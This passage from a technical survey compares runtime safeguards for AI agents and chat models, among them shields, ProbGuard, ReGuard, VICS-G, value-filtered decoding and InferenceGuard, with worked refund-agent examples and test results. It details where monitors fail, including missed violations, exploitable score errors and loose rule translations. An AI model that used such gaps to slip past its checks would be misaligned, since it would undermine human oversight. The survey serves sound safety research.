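| GPT-4o, every rule absolute | 82.0%, 81.6% | 18.1%, 15.0% | 75, 80 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4%, 91.7% | 5.6%, 4.0% | 31, 34 |

The drop in false alarms is what one would expect from softer rules, but ShieldAgent also had better tools for establishing facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent give feedback to a working agent. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share in which it followed the policies rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on the shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software development site.

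Little of the formal guarantee remains. The check of each rule is exact once the facts are fixed, but models supply many of those facts, and an action that certainly breaks a rule can pass if the rule has a low weight. A weight is wrong for rule 1 of the refund agent, because the shop doesn't want customer data to leak even when the weighted total favors the action. A weight may suit rule 3 better, because several weak signs that a reason is bad can together justify blocking a refund.

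### An exact analysis of a learned model

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, learns a model of the agent and uses formal verification to compute what the model implies. The paper describes a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. It must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that checks only this rule would react when the ten minutes were up, whereas ProbGuard estimates the danger as soon as the robot leaves.

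An expert first picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and estimates

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow it. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the recordings. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called PRISM computes the probability that the robot never reaches an unsafe state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

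Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next turns it off with probability 0.8, which ends the danger, and leaves the room with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.7. With K and L for the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and from outside,

K = 0.8 + 0.2L and L = 0.7K

The solution is K = 0.93 and L = 0.65. At θ = 0.7, ProbGuard intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. At θ = 0.95, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on.

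This is the value function from the learned methods, and ProbGuard applies a cut-off to it, as Einbinder and colleagues propose for text. Unlike with the learned methods, a person can inspect the chain and trace a high risk to particular moves between states. The calculation is exact for the chain, so any error must come from the estimated probabilities or the choice of states.

Statistics can limit the first kind of error. With enough recordings, ProbGuard's estimate satisfies

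Pr(|estimated safety − true safety| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value with at least 95% confidence. This margin is still wide for rare disasters, since an agent with an estimated safety of 99% could fail 11% of the time. For the household tasks, the bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and Wei used 30 per task, so the bound doesn't cover the models they tested.

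ProbGuard was also tested on a driving system, where the full bound requires too many runs to be practical. The car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, so tiny errors in the estimated probabilities of the rare moves have an enormous effect on the predicted risk. A weaker bound needs only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that any move missing from the recordings is impossible. Neither bound accounts for a poor choice of states. If the risk also depends on something the states omit, such as how full the pot is, more recordings won't correct the estimate.

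The household experiment used GPT-4o-mini in a simulator. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

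Stopping the agent at the strictest setting removed most of the danger but also most of the agent's usefulness. Warning it at the same threshold preserved about 80% of the completed tasks, but more than five times as many runs ended badly as with stopping, because the agent could ignore the warning.

In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance. One warning came 38.7 seconds ahead with θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, the shortest of which is too late for a driver or a planning program to use.

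### A learned monitor with a learned way out

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause the crash it was trying to avoid. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, as a correcting shield does, but it learns both when to step in and what to do instead.

The designer supplies a margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from failure. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. A negative margin means failure. With z for the agent's record of the run so far, the safety value is

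V(z) = the highest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin from now on

If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does. The situations where V is zero or above therefore play the role of the winning region in shield synthesis. ProbGuard predicts what the agent will probably do, whereas V depends on the best that any agent could do. For a single action a,

Q(z, a) = the smaller of the next margin and the expected V after a

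ReGuard allows the agent's action if Q is positive and otherwise switches to its fallback, which searches for the action with the highest Q. A synthesized shield would use the worst possible result instead of the expected one.

One of the shopping tests shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A cart holds seven items costing $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, in that order. Each removal lowered the total, but the third made it impossible to meet the budget. Even if the agent used its last two removals on the most expensive items left, the remaining two would cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. ReGuard removed a different set of five and finished at $40.94.

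Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by reinforcement learning in simulators, starting from a language model with one billion parameters. They treated the model's score for each next token as its Q-value. During training they restricted the choice to tokens that the original model considered likely, because optimizing for safety over the entire vocabulary tends to produce gibberish. In use, the fallback draws each token with a probability proportional to

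e^((base score + β × Q) / T)

where β sets the weight of safety and T the randomness. This is exponential reweighting again, so the design puts a hard switch in front of a softly steered fallback.

In the main test, language models steered a simulated car past obstacles they knew only from a text description. When the guardrails did all the steering, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similar guardrail with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, in the same role with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. The shopping test is weaker evidence because it had only eight carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each handled seven of them, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model handled five.

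Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a classifier of the same size that stops the run when it predicts that the next action will lead directly to failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before the crash, but the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a good fallback hardly helped, since the classifier often detected the danger only when a crash was unavoidable. ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback together, so the monitor can intervene while the fallback can still prevent a crash.

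In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by a second language model. It intervened at 62% of the steps and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver.

ReGuard uses the reasoning behind the shield's safety proof but lacks the proof's guarantee. If Q were exact, the agent would stay in the safe region whenever the worst outcomes did not differ much from the expected ones. But the learned Q overestimates the fallback's ability to prevent failures. Of the actions after which the fallback could not have prevented a failure, ReGuard flagged only 56% as unsafe. Training also needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, and a new safety requirement means training again.

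### Scoring actions by the ways they leave to finish

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for guiding vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method scores an action by the chance that the robot will still finish its task safely, because a robot that stands still avoids most accidents but completes no tasks.

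In its basic form, the ideal rule is

q(a) ∝ π(a) × P(the task ends safely and successfully | a)

where π(a) is the policy's own probability for action a, and the second factor assumes that the same policy continues afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues call a more general version of this factor, which also weighs rewards and costs, the feasible-future mass. The basic rule has the same form as the one NADO uses for text, with safe completion as the condition.

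Suppose a robot is choosing among three movements, none of which causes a collision (the numbers are invented):

| Movement | Policy's probability | Chance of finishing safely | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push forward again | 0.6 | 0.1 | 29% |
| Go around the table | 0.3 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Enter a narrow gap | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The ideal rule guides the robot softly by shifting probability toward the detour, and it sets a hard limit by giving the gap zero probability, because the robot would never get out. That zero depends on the robot's policy, and a better controller might get through. MENTOR's game, in contrast, tests whether any strategy for complying remains, even if the agent is unlikely to find it.

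Since nobody can compute the chance of finishing exactly, the practical version, VICS-G, relies on a hand-designed score and needs no training. It steps in only after an alarm, for instance when the robot is about to repeat a movement that has just failed. It then compares the sampled movement with up to 12 likely alternatives, using

log π(a) + a term for immediate safety + a small term for future prospects

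The last term comes from the run's recent history. Nguyen and colleagues prove that VICS-G picks the best available candidate if the errors in its score are small enough compared with the gaps between candidates, and if no remaining dead end scores higher than that candidate. They don't show that the score used in practice meets these conditions. The theorem also doesn't help if the alarm doesn't go off, because the robot then carries out its original choice, even if that choice leads to a dead end.

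They tested VICS-G in simulated homes, where robots had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them. The safety cost measures events such as collisions. Two of the six settings show the range of results, along with a decoder that considers only immediate safety:

| Task | Method | Successful runs | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Policy alone | 78.0% | 7.97 |
| | Immediate safety only | 67.5% | 0.93 |
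| | VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 |
| Fetch an object | Policy alone | 48.8% | 15.05 |
| | Immediate safety only | 30.8% | 2.97 |
| | VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 |

Across all six settings, VICS-G reduced the cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept success within 2.5 percentage points of the policy alone. The decoder for immediate safety reduced the cost much further in most settings, but it lowered success by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, partly because its runs often ended early.

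The term for future prospects explains only part of the gain. Switching it on with everything else unchanged lowered the cost in four settings, but in the object-finding task above it raised the cost and reduced success by three points. Much of the benefit probably comes from the alarm and from not repeating failed movements.

A variant called VICS-S first uses symbolic rules to decide which movements are eligible, then ranks those by the same score. It did better than VICS-G on the fetching task above, with 52.3% success and a cost of 8.12. With a safety-trained version of the robot policy, it raised success from 57.0% to 58.7% but increased the cost by 38%.

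The most direct test of the idea used simulation to estimate the chance of finishing. At one early point in a run, the system tried up to three movements, simulated four continuations of each and chose the movement that most often led to completion without a safety cost. On the fetching task with the safety-trained policy, this raised the share of runs that were successful and free of safety costs from 27.9% to 30.2%, a difference of four runs out of 172. Four continuations are too few to distinguish a 5% chance of failure from none, and simulating more at every step would be slow.

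## How strong the guarantees are

Many of the systems described so far come with a theorem, and several had no violations in their tests. Finding no violations is weaker evidence than it looks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but a guard that misses 0.8% of such attacks would do the same about 6% of the time. A theorem can rule out more than a test can, though how much depends on the kind of guarantee and its premises.

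### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that no run breaks the specification. A synthesized shield provides it for every sequence of results that its model of the environment allows. Gadginmath and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for models that generate images or robot movements by refining random noise step by step. A function h measures how safe a sample is, and a finished sample is acceptable if h is at least zero. Pure noise rarely meets that standard, so the method starts with a looser one and tightens it at each step. At each step, the program draws the random noise and then computes the smallest correction that keeps the sample within the current standard. Because the correction comes after the draw, the guarantee holds for every possible sequence of draws. A shield has the same advantage, since it checks a call that the model has already written. The method requires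 somebody to write h down, which is feasible for the distance to an obstacle but not for whether a refund is justified.

A slightly weaker guarantee is that a run is "almost surely" safe, meaning that violations have probability zero. A fair coin tossed forever almost surely lands heads at some point, although an endless series of tails is conceivable. For text of limited length, the two guarantees are equivalent, because there are only finitely many possible outputs and one with probability zero never appears. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for InferenceGuard, a system that steers chat responses, but the proof relies on premises that are hard to meet.

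Other guarantees allow some risk but limit it, with a stated confidence. ProbGuard gives such a bound, assuming that future runs behave like the recorded ones. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) combines statistics with a proof. Experts prove in advance which actions are safe for a whole family of environments, given bounds on some unknown quantities. During the run, the shield infers those bounds from what it observes. A run can go wrong only if a true quantity lies outside its inferred bounds, and the statistical method limits the probability of this. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* addresses a harder case, in which several very different hypotheses about the world are plausible. It derives bounds on the probability of a violation under the true hypothesis without knowing which one that is. This works only if the true hypothesis is among those considered.

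The weakest guarantee is that a method does not make violations more likely. Einbinder and colleagues prove this for value-filtered decoding, which removes every option whose value falls below a cut-off. A method that lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 16% to 15.9% would satisfy this guarantee.

| Guarantee | Example | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| No violation in any run | Synthesized shield | The model of the environment includes every possible result |
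| Violations have probability zero | InferenceGuard's theorem | The cost model measures harm correctly, and the system finds the optimal policy |
| Risk below a limit, with stated confidence | ProbGuard's bound | Future runs behave like the recorded ones |
| No less safe than before, on average | Value-filtered decoding | The value function is exact |

### Small risks add up

If each decision has a probability p of being unsafe and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe decision in n is

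1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example of exponential reweighting, a steering strength λ of 5 reduced the chance of an unsafe call from 30% to 0.29%. Over a run with many such decisions, the risk is much higher:

| λ | One decision | 50 decisions | 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1% |

Real decisions are rarely independent. If a single misunderstanding causes all the unsafe calls, they cluster in a few runs and the risk per run is lower. That risk can never exceed n × p, which is 14.4% for 50 decisions at λ = 5, so independence is close to the worst case here.

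A developer can compensate for longer runs with slightly stronger steering. To keep the total risk at 1%, λ has to be about 7.7 for 50 decisions and 10 for 500, assuming a perfect score.

Risk accumulates in this way when a limit applies to each decision separately, but not when it applies to the value function, which predicts how the whole output will end. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the expected value is at least c at every step, the complete response is safe with probability at least c, however long it is. The risk still adds up across conversations. A shop that handles 10,000 conversations a day, each safe with probability 99%, can expect about 100 unsafe ones a day.

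### A cut-off on the value

Value-filtered decoding, published in May 2026, offers the closest controlled comparison between hard and soft intervention, because the experiments apply both to the same learned score. With p(z) for the base model's probability of option z and V(z) for its value, the filtered distribution is

q(z) = p(z) / Z if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the options that pass. Of all distributions that exclude the options below c, this one is closest to the base model in KL divergence.

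In the earlier example of a large refund, a cut-off compares with reweighting as follows. The last three columns give the probability of a refund:

| Customer's reason | Value of refunding | Base model | Reweighting, λ = 5 | Cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera arrived broken | 0.95 | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Changed their mind after eight months | 0.2 | 60% | 3% | 0% |

If the values are exact, the filter never makes the model less safe on average. Removing the lowest numbers from a weighted average can't lower it, so filtering the last token can't reduce the expected safety. The same argument applies to the token before it, and so on back to the beginning. The average is only over the model's random choices, so the result holds for every prompt, including a hostile one. Every response the filter allows to continue also has at least probability c of ending safely.

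That minimum does not hold for agents, because tool results are also random. Suppose c is 0.95 and the refund agent proposes locking an order before verifying the customer. This call had a value of 0.99 in the earlier example, so it passes the filter. But if the first verification attempt then fails, the best remaining call has a value of 0.9 and nothing passes. The agent could then take the highest-value call, which is never worse on average than following the base model, so the average improvement still holds.

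### Limiting needless interventions

A filter can also disturb responses that would have been safe without it. Einbinder and colleagues bound the probability of this for a whole response. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that the value ever drops below c in a response that ends safely is at most

(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

The proof tracks the odds against safety, (1 − V) / V, as the response grows. Among responses that end safely, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next. Since the odds are also never negative, Ville's inequality implies that, among these responses, they reach k times their starting value with probability at most 1/k.

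Suppose p is 0.9, so the odds that a response is unsafe start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall below 0.5, those odds must rise more than ninefold, past 1 to 1. At most one safe response in nine, or 11%, can ever reach that point. The bound is 3% with a cut-off of 0.2 and 44% with 0.8. With 0.9 it is 100%, which provides no guarantee.

In practice the value is an estimate, so the odds may not stay constant on average and the bound may fail. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the cut-off using examples that were not used to train the score. Suppose a developer has 99 safe responses from the base model and accepts needless interventions on 5% of safe responses. The developer finds the lowest estimated value in each response and sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest of these 99 values. If the next safe response resembles the others, its lowest value is equally likely to have any rank among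 the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off.

The guarantee limits how often the filter intervenes on safe responses, but not how many unsafe responses it misses. The calibration procedure therefore works with any score, even a useless one. If the score were random, a filter calibrated to intervene on 5% of safe responses would also intervene on only about 5% of unsafe ones.

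A developer could calibrate on unsafe responses in the same way, to limit how often the filter misses them. This still wouldn't ensure that the replacement is safe. Calibration also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones, but a fraudster can look for messages that are scored wrongly and keep sending them.

### What the filter did in tests

The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model to answer chat prompts. These are the results for different limits on needless interventions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness:

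| Limit on needless interventions | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

Without a filter, 84% of responses were harmless, so the strictest limit brought no measurable gain in safety. The filter changed about 17% of the responses. It changed at most 5% of the safe ones, which accounts for at most about four of those 17 percentage points, so the other changes must have affected responses that would have been unsafe. Apparently the filter rewrote most of the unsafe responses without making them safe. A low cut-off removes only the most dangerous next words, and the model can still produce a different unsafe answer with the words that remain.

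A filter that improves responses on average can still make individual responses worse. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model gave advice on planning a heist, while the filtered version discussed gemstones and jewelry-making. But when another user asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the base model warned against it and the filtered version listed tactics.

The filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than three soft or partly random methods that used the same score, at similar levels of safety. The other methods changed every response. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and sometimes better. Einbinder and colleagues also confirmed that the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen limit.

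The program doesn't quite implement the hard rule in the theorems. It samples up to 40 candidates for each token and takes the first whose value meets the cut-off. If none does, it still takes the one with the highest value. The fallback rate was below 10% in nearly all settings but reached 68% on HH-RLHF at the loosest limit.

### How errors in the score spread

A learned score is always somewhat wrong, and stronger steering magnifies the errors. Suppose every estimated value is within η of the true one. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of this size can shift the probability of any set of outcomes at a given step by at most

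tanh(λη / 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 toward 1. An example shows how the shift comes about. An agent chooses between two calls that the base model considers equally likely. Their true values are 0.9 and 0.8, but the score is off by 0.1 in each case and swaps them. The better call then has these probabilities after reweighting:

| λ | With exact values | With swapped values | Shift |
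|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |

The shifts equal the bound exactly, so no tighter bound can hold in general.

Errors in the score can make unsafe calls more likely even when it ranks the options correctly. In the example with one safe and one unsafe call, the true values are 1 and 0. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the chance of an unsafe call at λ = 5 rises from 0.29% to 0.78%, and the chance of at least one unsafe call over 50 independent decisions rises from 13% to 32%.

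Errors in the score affect a cut-off differently than they affect reweighting. With a cut-off of 0.5, both calls in the table pass even if the score swaps their values, so the errors have no effect. With a cut-off of 0.85, the swap makes the filter block the better call and leave only the worse one, a shift of 100 points. The average value of the chosen call is then 0.80, compared with 0.84 under reweighting at λ = 5.

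The general formula explains the difference. Let M₊ be the probability that the base model gives to options whose true value is less than η above the cut-off, and M₋ the probability of those up to η below it. Z is again the total probability of the options that should pass. The largest possible shift is the greater of

M₊ / Z and M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋)

If Z is 0.9 and the options near the cut-off have a probability of 2% on each side, errors can shift the outcome by at most 2.2 percentage points. The cut-off therefore works well when most options are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but badly when many are borderline. A shop that has to judge doubtful reasons for refunds may well face many borderline options.

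The filter can be at least as safe as reweighting even when many values are near the cut-off. Einbinder and colleagues simulated such a case with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and errors chosen to mislead both methods. The filter's average value was 0.04 higher than reweighting's.

They also tested real models by adding random noise to the estimated values at each token. The noise ranged from none to twice the score's normal variation within a response. Across three datasets and five noise levels, the filter produced more harmless responses than reweighting in 14 of 15 settings. These are the percentages of harmless responses at the two extremes:

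| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Reweighting, no noise | Reweighting, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was safer, but the test provides little evidence about which method is more robust to errors. The filter was already safer without noise, and adding noise reduced its safety more than reweighting's on two datasets. Reweighting used a λ of 0.2, chosen to match the two methods' targets. At that strength, even the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two options by just 22%, so noise could hardly affect the result. Testing the claim that strong steering magnifies errors would require a much higher λ.

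Several of the 14 leads are also within the margin of error, which is about two to three points for each figure. The judge was again the Llama model that had labeled the training data, though Einbinder and colleagues agreed with its safety verdicts in 91.4% of 280 cases. The test covered only chat responses from small models, and random noise is less damaging than an attacker who looks for consistent mistakes.

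### InferenceGuard and almost sure safety

InferenceGuard makes a more ambitious claim about chat responses. Many methods limit only the average harm, which leaves room for rare disasters. Suppose a cost model assigns a harm score to each part of a response, and the total should stay within 10. If nine responses out of ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 100, the average is exactly 10. Ji and colleagues instead require every response to stay within the budget. Leaving out a discount on later tokens, with Cₜ for the cost of token t and d for the budget, the two constraints are

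average constraint: E[C₁ + … + C_T] ≤ d

almost sure constraint: P(C₁ + … + C_T ≤ d) = 1

InferenceGuard enforces the second by tracking the remaining budget and including it in the model's state. A response that exhausts its budget incurs a large penalty, which the theorem takes to be infinite. Any positive probability of going over budget would then make the expected cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost exceeds the budget with probability zero.

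The theorem assumes that some policy can answer within the budget and that the system has found the optimal policy. It defines safety by the cost model's scores, so a dangerous answer counts as safe if the cost model gives it a low score.

The working system only approximates that policy. It samples many continuations in blocks of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A small trained network predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget and how good it will be. When no continuation looks safe, the system tries again, but after the last attempt it continues with the candidates it has. The penalty is finite, and no theorem covers the network's prediction errors.

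On PKU-SafeRLHF, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget when the base model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. All of them did with Beaver-7B, which was trained for safety. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B responses therefore broke a constraint that, according to the theorem, is almost surely satisfied. The Beaver-7B result is less impressive than it sounds because the same cost model guided the search and measured the result. An independent judge might have found harm that the cost model overlooks.

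InferenceGuard still had the highest share of responses within budget among the methods that Ji and colleagues tested. Methods that added a fixed multiple of the safety cost to the score often kept the average cost reasonable but let some responses exceed the limit. They were also too cautious with answers that were already safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, 2026) has since reported a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness with a penalty of this kind. The best results came from sampling several complete responses and choosing among them.

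### Hard or soft, written or learned

The example with one safe and one unsafe call can separate the effects of a hard intervention from those of a good criterion. The base model proposes the unsafe call 30% of the time. A hard gate blocks the calls it recognizes as unsafe, and the model tries again. The table gives the risk of at least one unsafe call in 50 independent decisions:

| | Perfect criterion | Flawed criterion |
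|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0% | 19%, if the gate misses 1% of unsafe calls |
| Reweighting, λ = 5 | 13% | 32%, if each value is off by 0.1 |

The last column covers different kinds of flaws, so the 19% and 32% don't show which method tolerates errors better. But a hard gate that misses one unsafe call in a hundred is riskier than soft guidance with a perfect score.

Unlike a hard intervention, a soft one leaves a risk that adds up over a run, even when the criterion is right. It also changes more of the model's ordinary behavior. Both differences hold whether the criterion is written or learned.

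What a proof can cover depends on where the criterion comes from. Rule 2, which allows refunds only to the original payment method, defines a violation, so a proof can cover the rule itself. For a learned score, a proof can cover only the score, and the link between the score and actual harm has to be measured. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that formal guarantees are hard to state for classifiers that screen a model's text because "harmful behavior" has no natural specification. It instead verifies properties of the numbers inside the classifier, which reveals weaknesses that ordinary tests can miss. Such a proof can show that the classifier treats a whole region of inputs alike, but people still have to decide whether that region is harmful.

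## What happens when the rules are vague or wrong

A shield's proof assumes that its rules and facts are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against logical rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A deterministic program given a wrong rule or an incomplete fact makes the same wrong decision every time. Learned guidance relies on labeled examples, which can also be wrong.

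Four faults can come between what the shop wants and what its safeguard does:

| Fault | Example | Effect on a shield | Effect on learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule is mistranslated | The formula accepts verification after the order is open | Allows every early opening | No formula to get wrong, but annotators who misunderstood the rule pass their error on to the score |
| A rule is missing | Nobody wrote a rule about changing a delivery address | Allows every change | May discourage the change if similar cases went badly in the logs, otherwise does nothing |
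| A rule uses a vague term | "Good reason" | Cannot evaluate the formula until something decides what counts | Copies past judgments, including their inconsistencies |
| A fact is misread | A failed verification passes for a successful one | Applies the right rule to the wrong situation | Shifts the score by some amount, without a record of which fact was wrong |

A faulty formula makes a shield repeat the same mistake every time the formula applies. One complaint can be enough for a developer to find the formula, and correcting it fixes every later run. Flawed guidance instead changes how likely the agent is to make a mistake. In the earlier example, a flawed score raised the chance of an unsafe call from 0.29% to 0.78%, a change that no single conversation would reveal.

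### Formulas that look right

A translator could write rule 1 as G (open_order(x) → F verified_owner(x)). This is valid temporal logic and uses the right facts, but it only requires verification to happen eventually, so the shield would let the agent open a stranger's order before verifying ownership.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a planning language had the right meaning. They searched six databases in May 2026, and one reviewer screened the results. In a later check, three of them agreed on 32 of 37 records, but repeating the search turned up ten relevant papers that the first search had missed, including ShieldAgent.

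They graded the evidence for nine main claims on a four-step scale from High to Very Low. Two claims were rated Moderate and seven Very Low. A Very Low rating means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The translation figure was rated Very Low because it comes from a single benchmark with narrow tasks.

That benchmark is *Planetarium* (2024), which covers three toy domains, such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o produced descriptions that looked valid 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% were correct. The 34.2% figure is for the best fine-tuned model. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that descriptions can be valid in form far more often than they are correct in meaning.

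Small models still often write temporal logic formulas that are valid but have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) helps them by supplying relevant examples and restricting their output to valid syntax. For Mistral 7B, the share of valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

Better methods are much more accurate on clear sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write formulas for the same sentence, compares the formulas as automata, and uses the differences in meaning to steer the generators toward a common answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets. However, the filtering removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and a shop can't discard half of its policy for the same reasons. On driving law, the main obstacle was that the law refers to things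 for which the system had no defined fact.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks whose predictions must satisfy a logical formula. The best of the three models compared in full wrote a formula with exactly the right meaning for 16 of 18 tasks when given detailed descriptions. The paper distinguishes formulas that are too strict, which exclude valid outputs, from those that are too loose, which admit invalid ones. The network can never predict a wrongly excluded output if the formula is a hard constraint, but a soft constraint only biases its training.

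One overly strict formula kept only 2% of the valid outputs and lowered the network's accuracy score (F1) by 0.11. A loose formula that admitted 1.75 times as many outputs as it should lowered it by at most 0.03, probably because the network had learned from its training data to avoid the invalid ones. For a shield, though, a loose formula is more dangerous, because if it wrongly permits a call, only the agent's own habits protect the customer's data. The errors that Bortolotti and colleagues found tended to make formulas too loose.

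### What a bad translation costs an agent

MENTOR uses one language model to translate the manual into draft rules and another to write test traces and label each as compliant or not. A program applies the draft rules to the traces, compares the results with the labels, and sends disagreements back for revision. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove it, since both models can misread the same sentence.

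Different models then wrote the rules for the company operations tasks. The Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, and on 34% with rules written by either of two weaker models. Without the shield, it passed all five runs on 45% of tasks in one set of results and 28% in another, so the weaker models' rules may have cancelled the shield's entire benefit.

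Rules can make an agent less reliable even when a strong model translates them. Claude Opus 5 also wrote two sets of rules for AgentSpec, one with AgentSpec's own generation method and one with MENTOR's loop. On the video game tasks, Qwen3 passed all five runs on 44% of tasks without a guard, 23% with the rules from AgentSpec's method and 41% with those from MENTOR's loop. On the retail tasks, the two sets raised that share from 15% to 27% and 33%, respectively.

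### Catching silent errors

Some errors in translating rules into code are easy to catch because the code does not run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a language model that turned short rules into code and once called a function that did not exist. For three other rules, the code ran and looked plausible but was wrong, including one check that always returned "true". The researchers noticed these errors only while preparing the paper.

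The person who knows the policy often can't read the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines. *VERAFI* (2025) credits Bayless and colleagues with an approach in which a language model stores each logical rule with a plain-language version. Amazon has built this into a commercial service. According to Anand and colleagues, constraints generated in this way, by An and colleagues among others, had previously been used to check results afterwards, not to block an agent's calls.

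Another method is back-translation, which turns the rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested it by inserting 650 errors into access rules, for example by replacing one field of a patient's record with the whole record. The check found 94.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. The errors were artificial, and a translator's real mistakes may be subtler.

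### Rules that nobody wrote

Back-translation cannot find a rule that is missing from the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) calls the difference between the policy an organization wrote and the one it needs a policy gap. A shield that allows whatever no rule forbids will let harmful calls through when a prohibition is missing. The alternative is to block whatever no rule allows, which stops legitimate work when a permission is missing. People will quickly complain about blocked work, but a wrongly allowed call may go unnoticed for months.

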